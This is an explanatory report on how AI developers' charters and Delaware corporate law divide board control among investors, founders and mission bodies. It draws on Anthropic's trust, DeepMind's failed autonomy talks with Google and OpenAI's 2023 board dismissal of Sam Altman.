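# How AI developers' charters divide board seats among investors, founders and mission bodies

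## How a charter decides who elects the directors

A corporation's board of directors has legal authority over the company, including the authority to hire and dismiss its chief executive. The shareholders (in American law, stockholders) elect the board under rules set out in the company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, the founding document that the company files with the state. In the simplest case, every share carries one vote, and whoever holds most of the shares picks the whole board. But a charter can also divide the shares into classes and let each class fill its own seats. Start-ups have long used such classes to give board seats to the investors who fund them.

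Some AI developers have used their charters to let a *mission body* choose directors. A mission body is a trust, nonprofit or foundation that holds power over a company to keep it to a stated public purpose. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trustees with no financial stake in the company have the right to elect most of the directors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who served as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explains that company's reasoning. Its founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, and that laws and norms did not yet limit AI developers as they limit the makers of other powerful technologies. They wanted a legal structure that would commit the company to safety and still let investors profit.

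A mission body's real power depends on rules such as who may fill an empty seat. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules matter most.

### What the board decides, and how it votes

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. Most boards direct executives, who run the company between meetings, while the directors usually have other jobs. According to the State of Delaware's guide to the law, the board's decisions include the company's long-term plans and strategy and the hiring and firing of executive officers. Some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent.

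The rules for electing directors affect the release of a new AI model only indirectly. Executives normally decide whether to release it, unless the charter, the bylaws (the company's second, more detailed rulebook) or a board resolution gives that decision to someone else. The board can take the decision back and dismiss a chief executive who resists. Whoever controls the board therefore controls the release, provided the directors hear about it in time and are willing to act.

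Boards sometimes act abruptly. *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), the trial judge's opinion in a dispute over a translation software maker, describes one such meeting. On April 20, 2004, Trados's chief executive reported a larger quarterly loss than expected and lowered the year's revenue forecast. The directors fired him at the same meeting. They put the chief technology officer in charge temporarily and told him to consult two directors, both from venture capital firms, before taking any material action.

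A minority of directors can make a decision for the whole board. Under section 141(b), a majority of the total number of directors makes a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors can hold a meeting and three of them can bind the company. The charter or bylaws may require more, and the bylaws may lower the quorum to as little as a third of the board. The board can also act without a meeting if every member consents. It may delegate most of its powers to a committee, which can consist of a single director. The main exceptions are changes to the bylaws and most matters that the law requires the stockholders to approve. The group with the most seats on the full board therefore may not control a particular decision.

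A tied vote fails because half is not a majority. *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966) describes Giant Food, a grocery business in which the Cohen family held one class of stock, the Lehrman family held another, and each class elected two of the four directors. With all four present, neither family's directors could pass anything over the other's objection, and the families did disagree about how to run the business. As a last resort, under section 226 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, may appoint a custodian to run a company whose directors are hopelessly split, if the split threatens irreparable injury and the stockholders cannot end it.

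Companies generally prefer to build in a way to break deadlocks. One way is to have a *jointly designated independent director*, whom both groups must agree on and whose vote decides when they disagree. Another is to give one director extra votes, since under section 141(d) a charter may grant a director more or less than one vote. Suppose one member of a five-person board has three votes and the others have one each. A motion then needs four of the seven votes, so that member needs only one ally, while the other four must all vote together to win.

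### Share classes and the seats attached to them

All shares have the same rights unless the charter says otherwise. The ordinary kind is common stock, while *preferred stock*, the kind venture investors usually buy, has priority in payment and often carries a right to elect directors. When all stockholders vote together, the candidates with the most votes win, so a holder of just over half the votes will ordinarily fill every seat.

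A *class-elected director* is one whom only the holders of a particular class of stock may elect. Section 141(d) of the Delaware Code permits a charter to create such seats for any class or series and sets no minimum value for it, so a mission body can elect directors without a large financial stake. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold its Class T stock, which consists of a few shares with a very small financial claim, as Morley and colleagues noted. Under the original plan, those shares would elect first one, then two and finally three of five directors.

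A class's right to elect a director would mean little if other stockholders could remove that director the next day. Section 141(k) generally lets holders of a majority of the shares remove a director with or without cause, meaning with or without proof of misconduct or some similar ground. When a class elects a director, however, only that class votes on removing the director without cause. This protection does not apply to removal for cause. If the board is staggered, so that directors' terms end in different years, stockholders need cause to remove any director unless the charter provides otherwise. The section does not give directors the power to remove one another.

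These rules can turn a dispute over a chief executive into a dispute over the board. Eldon Klaassen held nearly all the common stock of Allegro Development, and with it most of the votes. According to Laster (2013), in *Klaassen v. Allegro*, Klaassen asked the court to declare that he was still chief executive. He also argued that he had removed two directors and filled three empty seats by signing a written consent. Delaware law allows stockholders to act by written consent unless the charter forbids it, so a board that plans to dismiss a chief executive needs to check who can remove its directors.

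Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, section 223 of the Delaware Code lets the directors in office fill an empty seat that all stockholders elect, but if a class of stock elects the seat, only the remaining directors elected by that class can fill it. So by default, investors' directors cannot fill a mission body's empty seat.

Investors may control a board even when the charter lets a mission body elect most of the directors, if the mission body leaves seats empty. Suppose a trust may elect four of seven directors and investors may elect the other three. The trust has an *authorised majority*, the right to fill most of the seats. If it has chosen only two directors so far, the investors' three can outvote them, and the trust lacks a *seated majority*, a majority of the directors in office. Under Section 211(c) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a failure to elect enough directors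 does not by itself invalidate what the company does in the meantime.

To change the charter itself, Section 242(b) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* normally requires the board to adopt a resolution proposing the change and declaring it advisable, and then holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock to approve it. Stockholders cannot start the process or, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* puts it, amend a charter "against the will of the board of directors." If the change would harm the powers, preferences or special rights of one class, a majority of that class must also approve, even if the charter gives it no such vote. A class with a right to elect directors therefore gets a separate vote on any amendment that would take that right away.

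The drafting still matters, because a class with a right to three seats has a majority on a board of five but a minority on a board of seven. Unless the charter fixes the size of the board, the bylaws do, and bylaws are usually easier to change. A charter can avoid the problem by giving the class a majority of the seats, whatever their number, or a veto over the size of the board. Wachovia Capital Partners, a bank-owned investor in Trados, had a veto over board size, as well as over new shares, dividends and any change of control. Lawyers call these rights protective provisions, but *reserved veto* is a more descriptive name, since the holder can block listed decisions without controlling the board.

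### Directors do not represent the people who elected them

Under Delaware law, directors owe "fidelity to the corporation and all of its shareholders" and have no special duty to the class that elected them, according to a 1987 ruling quoted in Morris James' *Directors Designated By Investors Owe Fiduciary Duties to the Company*. The law firm gives the example of the takeover battle for Airgas, in which the bidder, Air Products, persuaded stockholders to elect its three nominees to the Airgas board. The three hired their own advisers, concluded that the Air Products offer was too low, and voted with their colleagues to keep the company's takeover defence in place.

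Trados is the harder case because the investors' directors had strong reasons to favor the preferred stockholders over the common. Venture firms had designated five of the seven directors. In July 2005 the board sold the company for $60 million. Under the charter, a sale entitled the preferred stockholders to $57.9 million before the common stockholders received anything. The first $7.8 million went to managers under a bonus plan that the board had adopted to encourage them to pursue a sale. The preferred stockholders received the remaining $52.2 million, and the common stockholders received nothing.

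A common stockholder sued, arguing that the board should have kept the company going in the hope of a better outcome. Laster found that common and preferred stockholders had different incentives. Preferred stock with a fixed claim behaves somewhat like debt. Its holders can lose more from a fall in the company's value than they gain from a rise, so they may favour a certain sale over a risky plan worth more on average. The conflict is worst at companies that, like Trados, are neither failures nor great successes. Trados's revenue grew every year, yet the director from the venture firm Sequoia had told his partners that they could do little more than "hope to recover a portion of invested capital."

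Three of the venture directors also owed duties to their own funds. The court held that owing duties to two organizations does not weaken either duty, so a director faces a conflict whenever the organizations' interests conflict. An *interlocking director*, who sits on the boards of both a controlling body and the company it controls, can face the same problem. In all, six of the seven Trados directors failed to qualify as disinterested and independent. That triggered Delaware's strictest standard of review, which requires directors to prove that a deal was entirely fair.

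The directors won anyway. Laster was scathing about the process, but found that under the company's business plan the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, so its holders were not harmed when they received nothing. The ruling is therefore less of a deterrent than its account of directors' duties might suggest. Laster did reject the view, which some scholars had drawn from an earlier case, that a board elected by preferred stockholders may favour them at the expense of common stockholders. On Laster's reading, directors must honour the preferred stockholders' contractual rights and otherwise use their discretion for the common stockholders, whoever elected them.

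Investors' directors may not simply serve the investors, and in an ordinary corporation a mission body's directors may not simply serve the mission. They may spend money on safety or charity if they can justify it as good for stockholders in the long run, but not as an end in itself.

### What changes in a public benefit corporation

The company's legal form matters because of that last restriction. A *public benefit corporation*, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* define PBCs and set out this duty. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of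 humanity."

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form had existed since 2013, but the Delaware Court of Chancery did not rule on what it means for directors' duties until July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* MPower Financing, a student-loan company organised as a PBC, was running short of cash. A committee of independent directors approved a rescue by two existing lenders that could raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, under the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, report that the court held that *Revlon* does not apply to PBC directors because it is inconsistent with their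 duty to balance stockholders' interests with other interests.

The court then dismissed the claims under section 365(b). Under that section, a PBC director who makes a balancing decision satisfies the duties owed to stockholders and the company if the decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The case was easy to defend because the stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had challenged only its search for a better price, not how it weighed the other interests. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the court alluded to a stricter review for sales of control without deciding whether it applies.

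PBC law lets directors put the mission ahead of profit in a given case but does little to make them do so. Under section 365(b), they owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. Only stockholders may sue to enforce the balancing duty, and under section 367 they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The company must report to its stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Because the law leaves so much to the directors' judgment, the choice of directors matters more in a PBC than in other companies. Directors who care mainly about returns could strike a very different balance from directors who care mainly about safety, and both balances could be lawful.

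### The agreements behind the charter

A charter is a public filing, but it often does not fully show who elects the directors. Stockholders may also sign a *voting agreement* that commits them to vote their shares in a certain way, which section 218 of the Delaware Code expressly allows. For example, a charter might provide that all stockholders vote together to fill a seat, while a voting agreement binds most of them to support whomever a founder names. Anyone who read only the charter would miss the founder's power. Unlike a charter right, a voting agreement binds only the people who signed it.

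An *investors' rights agreement* is a contract between the company and its investors that typically covers matters such as access to financial information. It sometimes provides for a *board observer*, who may attend board meetings but not vote. A *trust agreement* sets a mission body's internal rules. Morley and colleagues describe three documents in Anthropic's case. The charter creates the Class T shares and entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major actions. The trust agreement covers how trustees join and leave, and who may enforce the trust's terms. A further agreement between the trustees and the company lets the trustees ask for information and resources, which the company may withhold on some grounds, such as customer confidentiality.

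Private companies seldom have to publish agreements of this kind. Stockholders can inspect some of them for a proper purpose, but outsiders generally cannot. So when a company has released only its charter, outsiders can usually work out how many directors each class elects, but it is much harder for them to know whether a contract limits how the class votes.

### Why investors' seats usually end at a listing

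Preferred stock is mostly a feature of private companies. At Trados, the holders could convert their shares into common stock at any time, using a formula in the charter. Venture charters usually also convert all the preferred stock automatically when the company lists on a stock exchange in an offering above a certain size or price. Once no shares of the class remain, nobody can exercise its right to elect directors, and its vetoes lapse too.

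Existing investors and new buyers both have reasons to accept this. Priority in payment protects investors from a disappointing sale of the company while their shares are hard to sell. They need that protection less after a listing, when they can sell on the market. New buyers do not want to pay for common stock that ranks behind tens of millions or billions of dollars in older claims. An investor who wants to stay on the board after the listing must then win a vote of the stockholders as a whole or negotiate a new right of nomination.

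Shares convert only if their terms provide for it. A charter can leave a special class of stock and its board seats in place after a listing, and founders have often used high-vote common shares this way. A mission body can do the same if its shares have no conversion clause that a listing would trigger. Anthropic created its Class T stock as common stock.

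## Independent directors chosen jointly: the venture-capital board and DeepMind's proposal to Google

At a start-up backed by venture capital, founders and employees usually hold common stock, investors hold preferred stock, and each group elects some of the directors. Often neither group will let the other have a majority, so they agree on an outsider to hold the deciding seat. DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, later sought a version of this arrangement. Its founders tried unsuccessfully to get a separate legal structure, with a board divided among DeepMind, Google and outsiders.

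### How the two sides choose

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American venture-capital trade body, publishes templates for the main contracts in a venture deal. According to NVCA's *Model Legal Documents*, the templates are meant to set industry norms without favouring investors or founders. Lawyers fill in the blanks and adapt the terms to what the parties negotiate.

Under NVCA's template charter, the *Certificate of Incorporation*, preferred stockholders elect some directors, common stockholders elect others, and all stockholders voting together elect the rest, known as at-large directors. In the combined vote, each preferred share has one vote for each common share it could convert into.

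The charter alone does not guarantee an independent director, since whoever has the most votes could give an at-large seat to an ally. The parties prevent that with a voting agreement, and NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Voting Agreement* (2024) sets out several ways to choose the candidates its signers must vote for. A named investor might choose one director for as long as it keeps a minimum stake. Founders who still work at the company might choose another, by a majority of their combined shares. The chief executive takes another common seat. The template also provides for a "Mutual Director", who must not be affiliated with the company or any investor, and whom the other directors in office choose by mutual agreement.

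The founders can lose the chief executive's seat, even though it counts as a common seat. If the board replaces the chief executive, the signers must vote the old one off the board and the new one on. Suppose a board has two founders, one of them the chief executive, two directors chosen by investors, and an independent. If the independent sides with the investors to replace the chief executive, the founders also lose one of their two seats to someone they may have opposed.

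An earlier version of the template let stockholders choose the independent directors, who had to be acceptable to holders of a majority of the founders' shares and holders of a majority of the investors' shares, according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Supreme Court Interprets Private Company Voting Agreement*. Small changes to such wording can cause disputes. The law firm describes a company that instead required its independents to be acceptable to the directors each side had designated, and also reworded the clause on the founders' own seats. When the stockholders later came into conflict, one group argued that the agreement gave each person an equal say in nominating directors, regardless of how many shares they held.

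### Vacancies and deadlocks

A jointly chosen director can settle a dispute over a budget or a sale, but not one over who should hold that director's seat. The board provisions of the model voting agreement set no deadline for agreeing on a name and provide no arbitrator or default candidate. If one of the agreed methods no longer applies, the choice passes to all the stockholders under the charter. But it is not clear that a method stops applying when the directors disagree over a name, so the seat may stay empty.

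The model charter is clearer about other vacancies. If the preferred or common stockholders fail to fill one of their own seats, it stays vacant until they do. Either the stockholders or the remaining at-large directors can fill a vacant at-large seat. The voting agreement is stricter and allows only the agreed methods. NVCA advises lawyers to change the agreement if they want the board to be able to fill vacancies.

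On a five-seat board with two directors each for the founders and the investors, an empty independent seat gives each side a veto, like the one each family had at Giant Food. This benefits the side that prefers the status quo. If the investors want to dismiss the chief executive and the founders do not, the chief executive keeps the job until the deadlock ends or a court appoints a custodian.

The quorum rule can make vacancies more dangerous for a founder. Delaware's default quorum is a majority of all the seats, including the empty ones. NVCA recommends that a start-up's bylaws require a majority of the directors in office or a third of all the seats, whichever is greater, so that a company with several empty seats can still function. If a five-seat board has two investors' directors, one founder and two vacancies, the default rule requires all three directors to attend, so the founder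 can stop a meeting by staying away. Under the recommended rule, the two investors' directors can meet and act without the founder.

The parties can also give the investors' directors a veto over some decisions. The model charter includes an option under which certain board approvals, such as enlarging an employee share plan, require the agreement of a majority of the investors' directors. On these matters the founders and the independent director cannot outvote the investors, even if together they hold most of the seats.

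### How much power the deciding seat has

On a board with two founders' directors, two investors' directors and one independent (a 2–2–1 board), the independent has a fifth of the votes but decides every question on which the two sides disagree. One way to measure this kind of power is the *Shapley–Shubik index*, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954. If voters join the coalition in favour of a motion one at a time, one voter's arrival turns it from a losing coalition into a winning one. A voter's index is the share of all possible orderings in which that voter's arrival does this.

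If each side votes together, the 2–2–1 board effectively has three voters: the founders with two votes, the investors with two and the independent with one. A motion needs three votes, so no voter can pass it alone but any two can, and the second to join always decides the outcome. Each voter comes second in two of the six possible orderings, so each has an index of one third.

On a 3–3–3 board, founders, investors and independents have three seats each. If the founders vote as one bloc, the investors vote as another and the independents vote separately, there are five voters, who can join a motion in 120 different orders. A motion needs five of the nine votes, so an independent is decisive only when the motion already has exactly four, from one bloc and one other independent. There are four such pairs. Each pair can join in two orders, and so can the two voters who come last, so an independent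 is decisive in 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 orders. Each independent's index is therefore 16/120, or 2/15. The three independents together have 0.4, and the two blocs have 0.3 each.

| Board (founders–investors–independents) | Founders | Investors | Independents, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–2–1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2–2, independent seat empty | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| 1–2–1, one founder seat empty | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
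| 3–3–3, independents vote separately | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3–3–3, independents vote together | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The three independents have a higher total when they vote separately (0.4) than when they vote together. That total is the sum of the power of three people who may want different things, so it does not mean that they would get their way more often by splitting up. They cannot pass anything on their own, or stop anything that the founders and investors both want.

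If one founder's seat falls vacant on the 2–2–1 board, the investors have two of the four remaining votes. They can then block any motion and need only one more vote to pass one, so their power index doubles from one third to two thirds.

The index treats every ordering as equally likely, so it ignores who tends to agree with whom. If the independent always sides with the investors, a 2–2–1 board is in effect a 3–2 board, and the founders have no power. The index is therefore only a first estimate of each group's power, which also depends heavily on who the independents are.

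### Who controls start-up boards in practice

Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, traced the boards of 7,780 American start-ups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. They combined a commercial database with Form D filings, which companies make to the US securities regulator when they raise private capital and which list the directors. They classified each director as an executive, an investor or an independent. The commercial database often left out executives, and adding the filings changed who appeared to control the board in 49% of the yearly observations.

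In their study, a side controls the board if it has more than half the seats, or exactly half while the other side has fewer. Otherwise control is shared, and independent directors usually have the deciding vote. After the first round of venture funding, executives controlled 48% of boards and investors 20%, with the other 32% shared. After the second round, the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director (the 2–2–1 board). By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards.

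Shared control of a board often preceded investor control. When executives lost control from one year to the next, the board moved to shared control 71% of the time and directly to investor control otherwise. When shared control ended, investors took over 85% of the time. Founders who accept a jointly chosen director in an early round may therefore lose that protection when the company needs more money.

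Money seems to explain much of who gets control. Ewens and Malenko studied the effects of Amazon's 2006 launch of its cloud computing service, which spared many internet start-ups from buying expensive hardware and so reduced how much they needed from investors. In the industries that benefited most, executives became 19% more likely to control the board at the first funding round, relative to other industries, and investors became 25% less likely to. Control also shifted towards founders over the long term as venture capital became more plentiful. Investors controlled the board after the second round at 60% of the start-ups that first raised venture money in 2003, but at about 25% of those that first did so in 2013.

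An older and much smaller study found that shared control of boards was even more common. In Kaplan and Strömberg's 2003 analysis of just over 200 funding rounds, investors controlled 25% of boards, founders controlled 14%, and neither side controlled the remaining 61% (cited in Broughman, *Independent Directors and Board Control in Venture Finance*, 2008).

### Are the independents neutral?

Broughman explains these shared boards by likening the independent director to an arbitrator. In the paper's model, a board has one founder, one investor and one independent. The founder and the investor each make a proposal, and if the proposals differ, the independent must pick one. If both sides know what the independent wants, both will propose it, because the independent would choose whichever proposal came closer to it. The result can be a compromise that neither the founder nor the investor would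 have chosen if they had controlled the board.

The two sides compromise less when they are unsure what the independent director wants. Broughman gives an example in which the possible actions lie on a scale from 0, the founder's ideal, to 1, the investor's ideal, and the best action overall is at one half. The independent director's preference is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The founder then proposes one quarter, the investor proposes three quarters, and each expects to win half the time. Each has an expected payoff of 11/16, slightly less than the 12/16 they would get by agreeing on the midpoint. Both proposals are still far more moderate than what either side would do alone.

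In this model, an independent director who leans towards the founder does less damage than one who leans towards the investor. If the director favours the founder's plan when another would be better for the company as a whole, the investor can pay the founder to accept the better plan. If the director favours the investor's plan, the founder may not have the money to make a similar offer, so the company can end up with the worse plan.

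The founder has good reason to insist on a real say in appointing the independent director. Broughman (2010), in *The Role of Independent Directors in Startup Firms*, used data from Silicon Valley start-ups to illustrate several ways founders and investors choose someone unbiased. Their contracts typically require both sides to approve the independent director, either unanimously or by separate majorities of the common and preferred stockholders.

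Some of Ewens and Malenko's results fit the idea that independent directors act as arbitrators. They identified the venture firms that had most often replaced chief executives at their portfolio companies. When at least one of these firms joined the first funding round, the start-up was about a fifth more likely to have an independent director, and about a fifth more likely to have one with the deciding vote. One would expect this if founders wanted protection from investors who might dismiss them. Start-ups were also less likely to have an independent director with the deciding vote if one of their investors had previously backed a company run by the same founder or chief executive, perhaps because the two sides already trusted each other.

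A larger study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Outside Directors at Early-Stage Startups*, suggests otherwise. It covered 44,815 start-ups at the Series A stage, usually the first large funding round, and found that those whose founder had worked or studied with an early investor were more likely to appoint outside directors. That is hard to explain if outside directors mainly settle disputes between strangers. But the two findings are not directly comparable, because an early investor could count as an outside director in the larger study, whereas Ewens and Malenko excluded anyone affiliated with an investor and looked specifically at who had the deciding vote.

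Independents have more ties to investors than to founders. Ewens and Malenko searched for past links to a company's investors or executives through investments, boards and jobs in venture capital. About 20% of independents had such a link at the first round and 30% at the fourth, but only 1% had a link to executives. When Ewens and Malenko treated linked independents as representatives of the side they were linked to, 10–13% of the boards with shared control counted as under investor control and 1–3% as under executive control, while most still counted as shared.

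The hope of future appointments could also make independents lean towards investors, who sit on many boards and can offer more seats. This incentive seems weak for most of them, since the independents in the sample held an average of only 1.16 such seats over their careers. Start-ups also usually pay independents in common stock, which gives them a financial interest closer to the founders' than to the investors', and about a quarter of the independents had been founders themselves.

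Keeping the current seat may be a stronger incentive. The model voting agreement requires all the other directors to agree on an independent, but it includes optional wording that lets a majority of them have the independent removed. On a 2–2–1 board, removal takes three of the other four directors, so neither side can do it alone. But if a later funding round gives the investors a third seat, making the board 3–2–1, their directors become a majority of the five who choose the independent. They can then have the independent removed and reject every proposed successor, which leaves them with a 3–2 majority. An independent who understands this has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

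Ewens and Malenko could see who sat on each board but not how anyone voted, so their evidence on whether independent directors are neutral is indirect. It suggests that most independent directors are plausible arbiters when they join, that those with prior ties mostly lean towards investors, and that founders' ability to protect an independent director tends to shrink as the company raises more money.

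### DeepMind's attempt to share control with Google

DeepMind's founders were in a much weaker position than typical start-up founders because they had already sold the company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the lab in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. When Google bought the lab, the founders secured a promise of an ethics board. Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, reported that a separate agreement would put that board in control of any artificial general intelligence the lab created.

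From about 2015, DeepMind's founders tried to get something stronger. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that they had considered a legal structure like those nonprofits use (*Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, 2021). They believed that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

DeepMind's founders needed a structure that Google could not undo by itself, and board seats alone would not have provided one. DeepMind was an English company, and under English law a sole shareholder can normally dismiss any director and rewrite the articles of association, the nearest equivalent of an American charter. Founders of a start-up can protect a jointly chosen director with their own shares and a voting agreement that binds the investors, but DeepMind's founders had no shares left to vote.

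The new company was never created, so its board never had binding voting rules. But dividing nine seats into three equal groups shows roughly what Google would have given up. If DeepMind's three directors voted together, Google's three voted together and the three outsiders voted separately, DeepMind and Google would each have had an index of 0.3 and the outsiders a combined 0.4. Google, which had the final say on everything, would have needed the support of either DeepMind's directors or two outsiders. DeepMind and two outsiders could have withheld a model that Google wanted to release. If the board also had the power to dismiss the lab's chief executive, Google could no longer have done so alone.

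Who chose the outside directors would have mattered as much as the number of seats. If Google alone could appoint or reappoint them, it might have kept control in practice. If DeepMind and Google had to agree on each one, either could have left a seat empty by refusing, and if all three outside seats were empty, the board would have been split 3–3.

Google had strong reasons to refuse. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and another company in the group forgave about £1.1 billion of its debts that year. Google would probably have had to keep paying for research that others could stop it from using, at a time when AI was becoming central to its products. It was also under little pressure to compromise. A start-up that dislikes one investor's terms can look for another, but DeepMind could not leave without Google's consent. The founders could threaten to resign, which would have hurt Google,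 but they could not have taken the company with them.

In April 2021, Hassabis told staff that the talks were over, Olson reported. An ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Two years later, Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. The merged lab has its own safety committees, such as a Responsibility and Safety Council, but its executives run them. The committees can advise against releasing a model, but Google's leadership can overrule them.

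Google's leaders answer to the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Stockholders elect that board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half of the votes because they own most of a special class of stock with ten votes per share.

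## OpenAI up to 2025: a nonprofit board with no seats for investors

OpenAI's founders began with a nonprofit, which has no owners, whereas DeepMind's founders tried to win independence from a company that already owned DeepMind. OpenAI later accepted investors but gave them no vote. From 2019 to October 2025 the nonprofit's directors controlled the business and chose their own successors. In November 2023 four of them dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had the job back, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board.

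### A board that elected itself

OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware nonprofit corporation with no shares. Such a corporation can have members, who vote for directors much as stockholders do. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity regulator, includes the bylaws it adopted in January 2016, which made the directors the only members. Only members could elect directors, remove them with or without cause, set the number of seats or change the bylaws, so outsiders had no vote on these matters.

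In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it had decided it needed, largely for computing and staff. Investors and employees became limited partners, who share in a partnership's profits but do not run it. The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI LP. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion (OpenAI, 2019). Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Investors and employees also signed agreements that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake."

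The structure later gained more layers. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025), the nonprofit wholly owned a management company that controlled the for-profit business, while a holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in the operating company. These layers determined who received the profits, but the nonprofit's directors kept control.

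Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the partnership at one time. Those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts. OpenAI claimed only that its *independent* directors held no equity, but some reports described a stricter rule. Fortune (2023), for example, wrote that no director could have a financial interest in OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, did have a stake. By 2026 he put its value at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

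Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not used it. Since only the directors could elect new directors, this was presumably a contractual promise to elect Microsoft's choice. Microsoft went on to invest $13 billion without taking a voting seat.

### How four votes became enough

At the start of 2023 the board had nine directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other six were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Reid Hoffman, a venture investor; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Hoffman and Zilis left in March and Hurd in July, and nobody replaced them.

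A motion needs five votes when nine directors vote and four when six do. Sutskever, who later testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. The departures created the board majority he had been waiting for, one that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The empty seats also gave Altman a chance to shift the balance of the board. Three directors worked at OpenAI and three did not, so if each group voted together, neither could fill the vacancies. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2023) argued that Altman tried to break this deadlock by expelling Toner over a paper she had co-written. Without her, the three insiders would have outnumbered the two remaining outsiders and could have filled every vacancy with allies. Sutskever testified that he discussed Toner's removal with Altman and at one point favoured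 it, which supports part of this account. But three votes out of six could not remove her, so Altman would have needed her to resign, or D'Angelo or McCauley to vote against her.

Under the 2016 bylaws, four directors could act without warning the other two. A board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, and the board could act in writing only if all of them agreed. But the same six people were also the nonprofit's members, and members could act in writing by majority, without notice. So four of them could first remove Altman and Brockman as directors. The four would then be the entire board and could dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent.

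*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2023, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley all signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. OpenAI may have changed its 2016 bylaws by then. They allowed at most seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so it had presumably amended at least that limit.

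The board's announcement the next day gave one reason: Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). Toner later testified that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, 2026). The directors had the legal power to stop the release, but they could not use it without knowing about the launch. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was designed to resist pressure from investors but relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She said the directors seriously doubted whether they could believe what Altman told them.

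### Pressure from people without a vote

Nobody outside the board could remove the four directors. Microsoft had no advance warning of the dismissal. According to documents that Fortune reviewed, investors do not appear to have had a "key man" clause, which would have given them certain rights if a named executive left. But investors and staff controlled resources that OpenAI could not operate without.

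Computing gave Microsoft leverage over OpenAI. OpenAI depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models, and much of Microsoft's investment reportedly took the form of computing credits that OpenAI had not yet used. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly stood by the partnership, so this leverage remained implicit.

Microsoft's job offers put more direct pressure on the board. Nadella offered to hire Altman and Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and then the rest of OpenAI's staff. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella testified that he also wanted to stop the pair from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), they made up over 90% of the staff and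 wanted Altman back and the board gone. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal days earlier.

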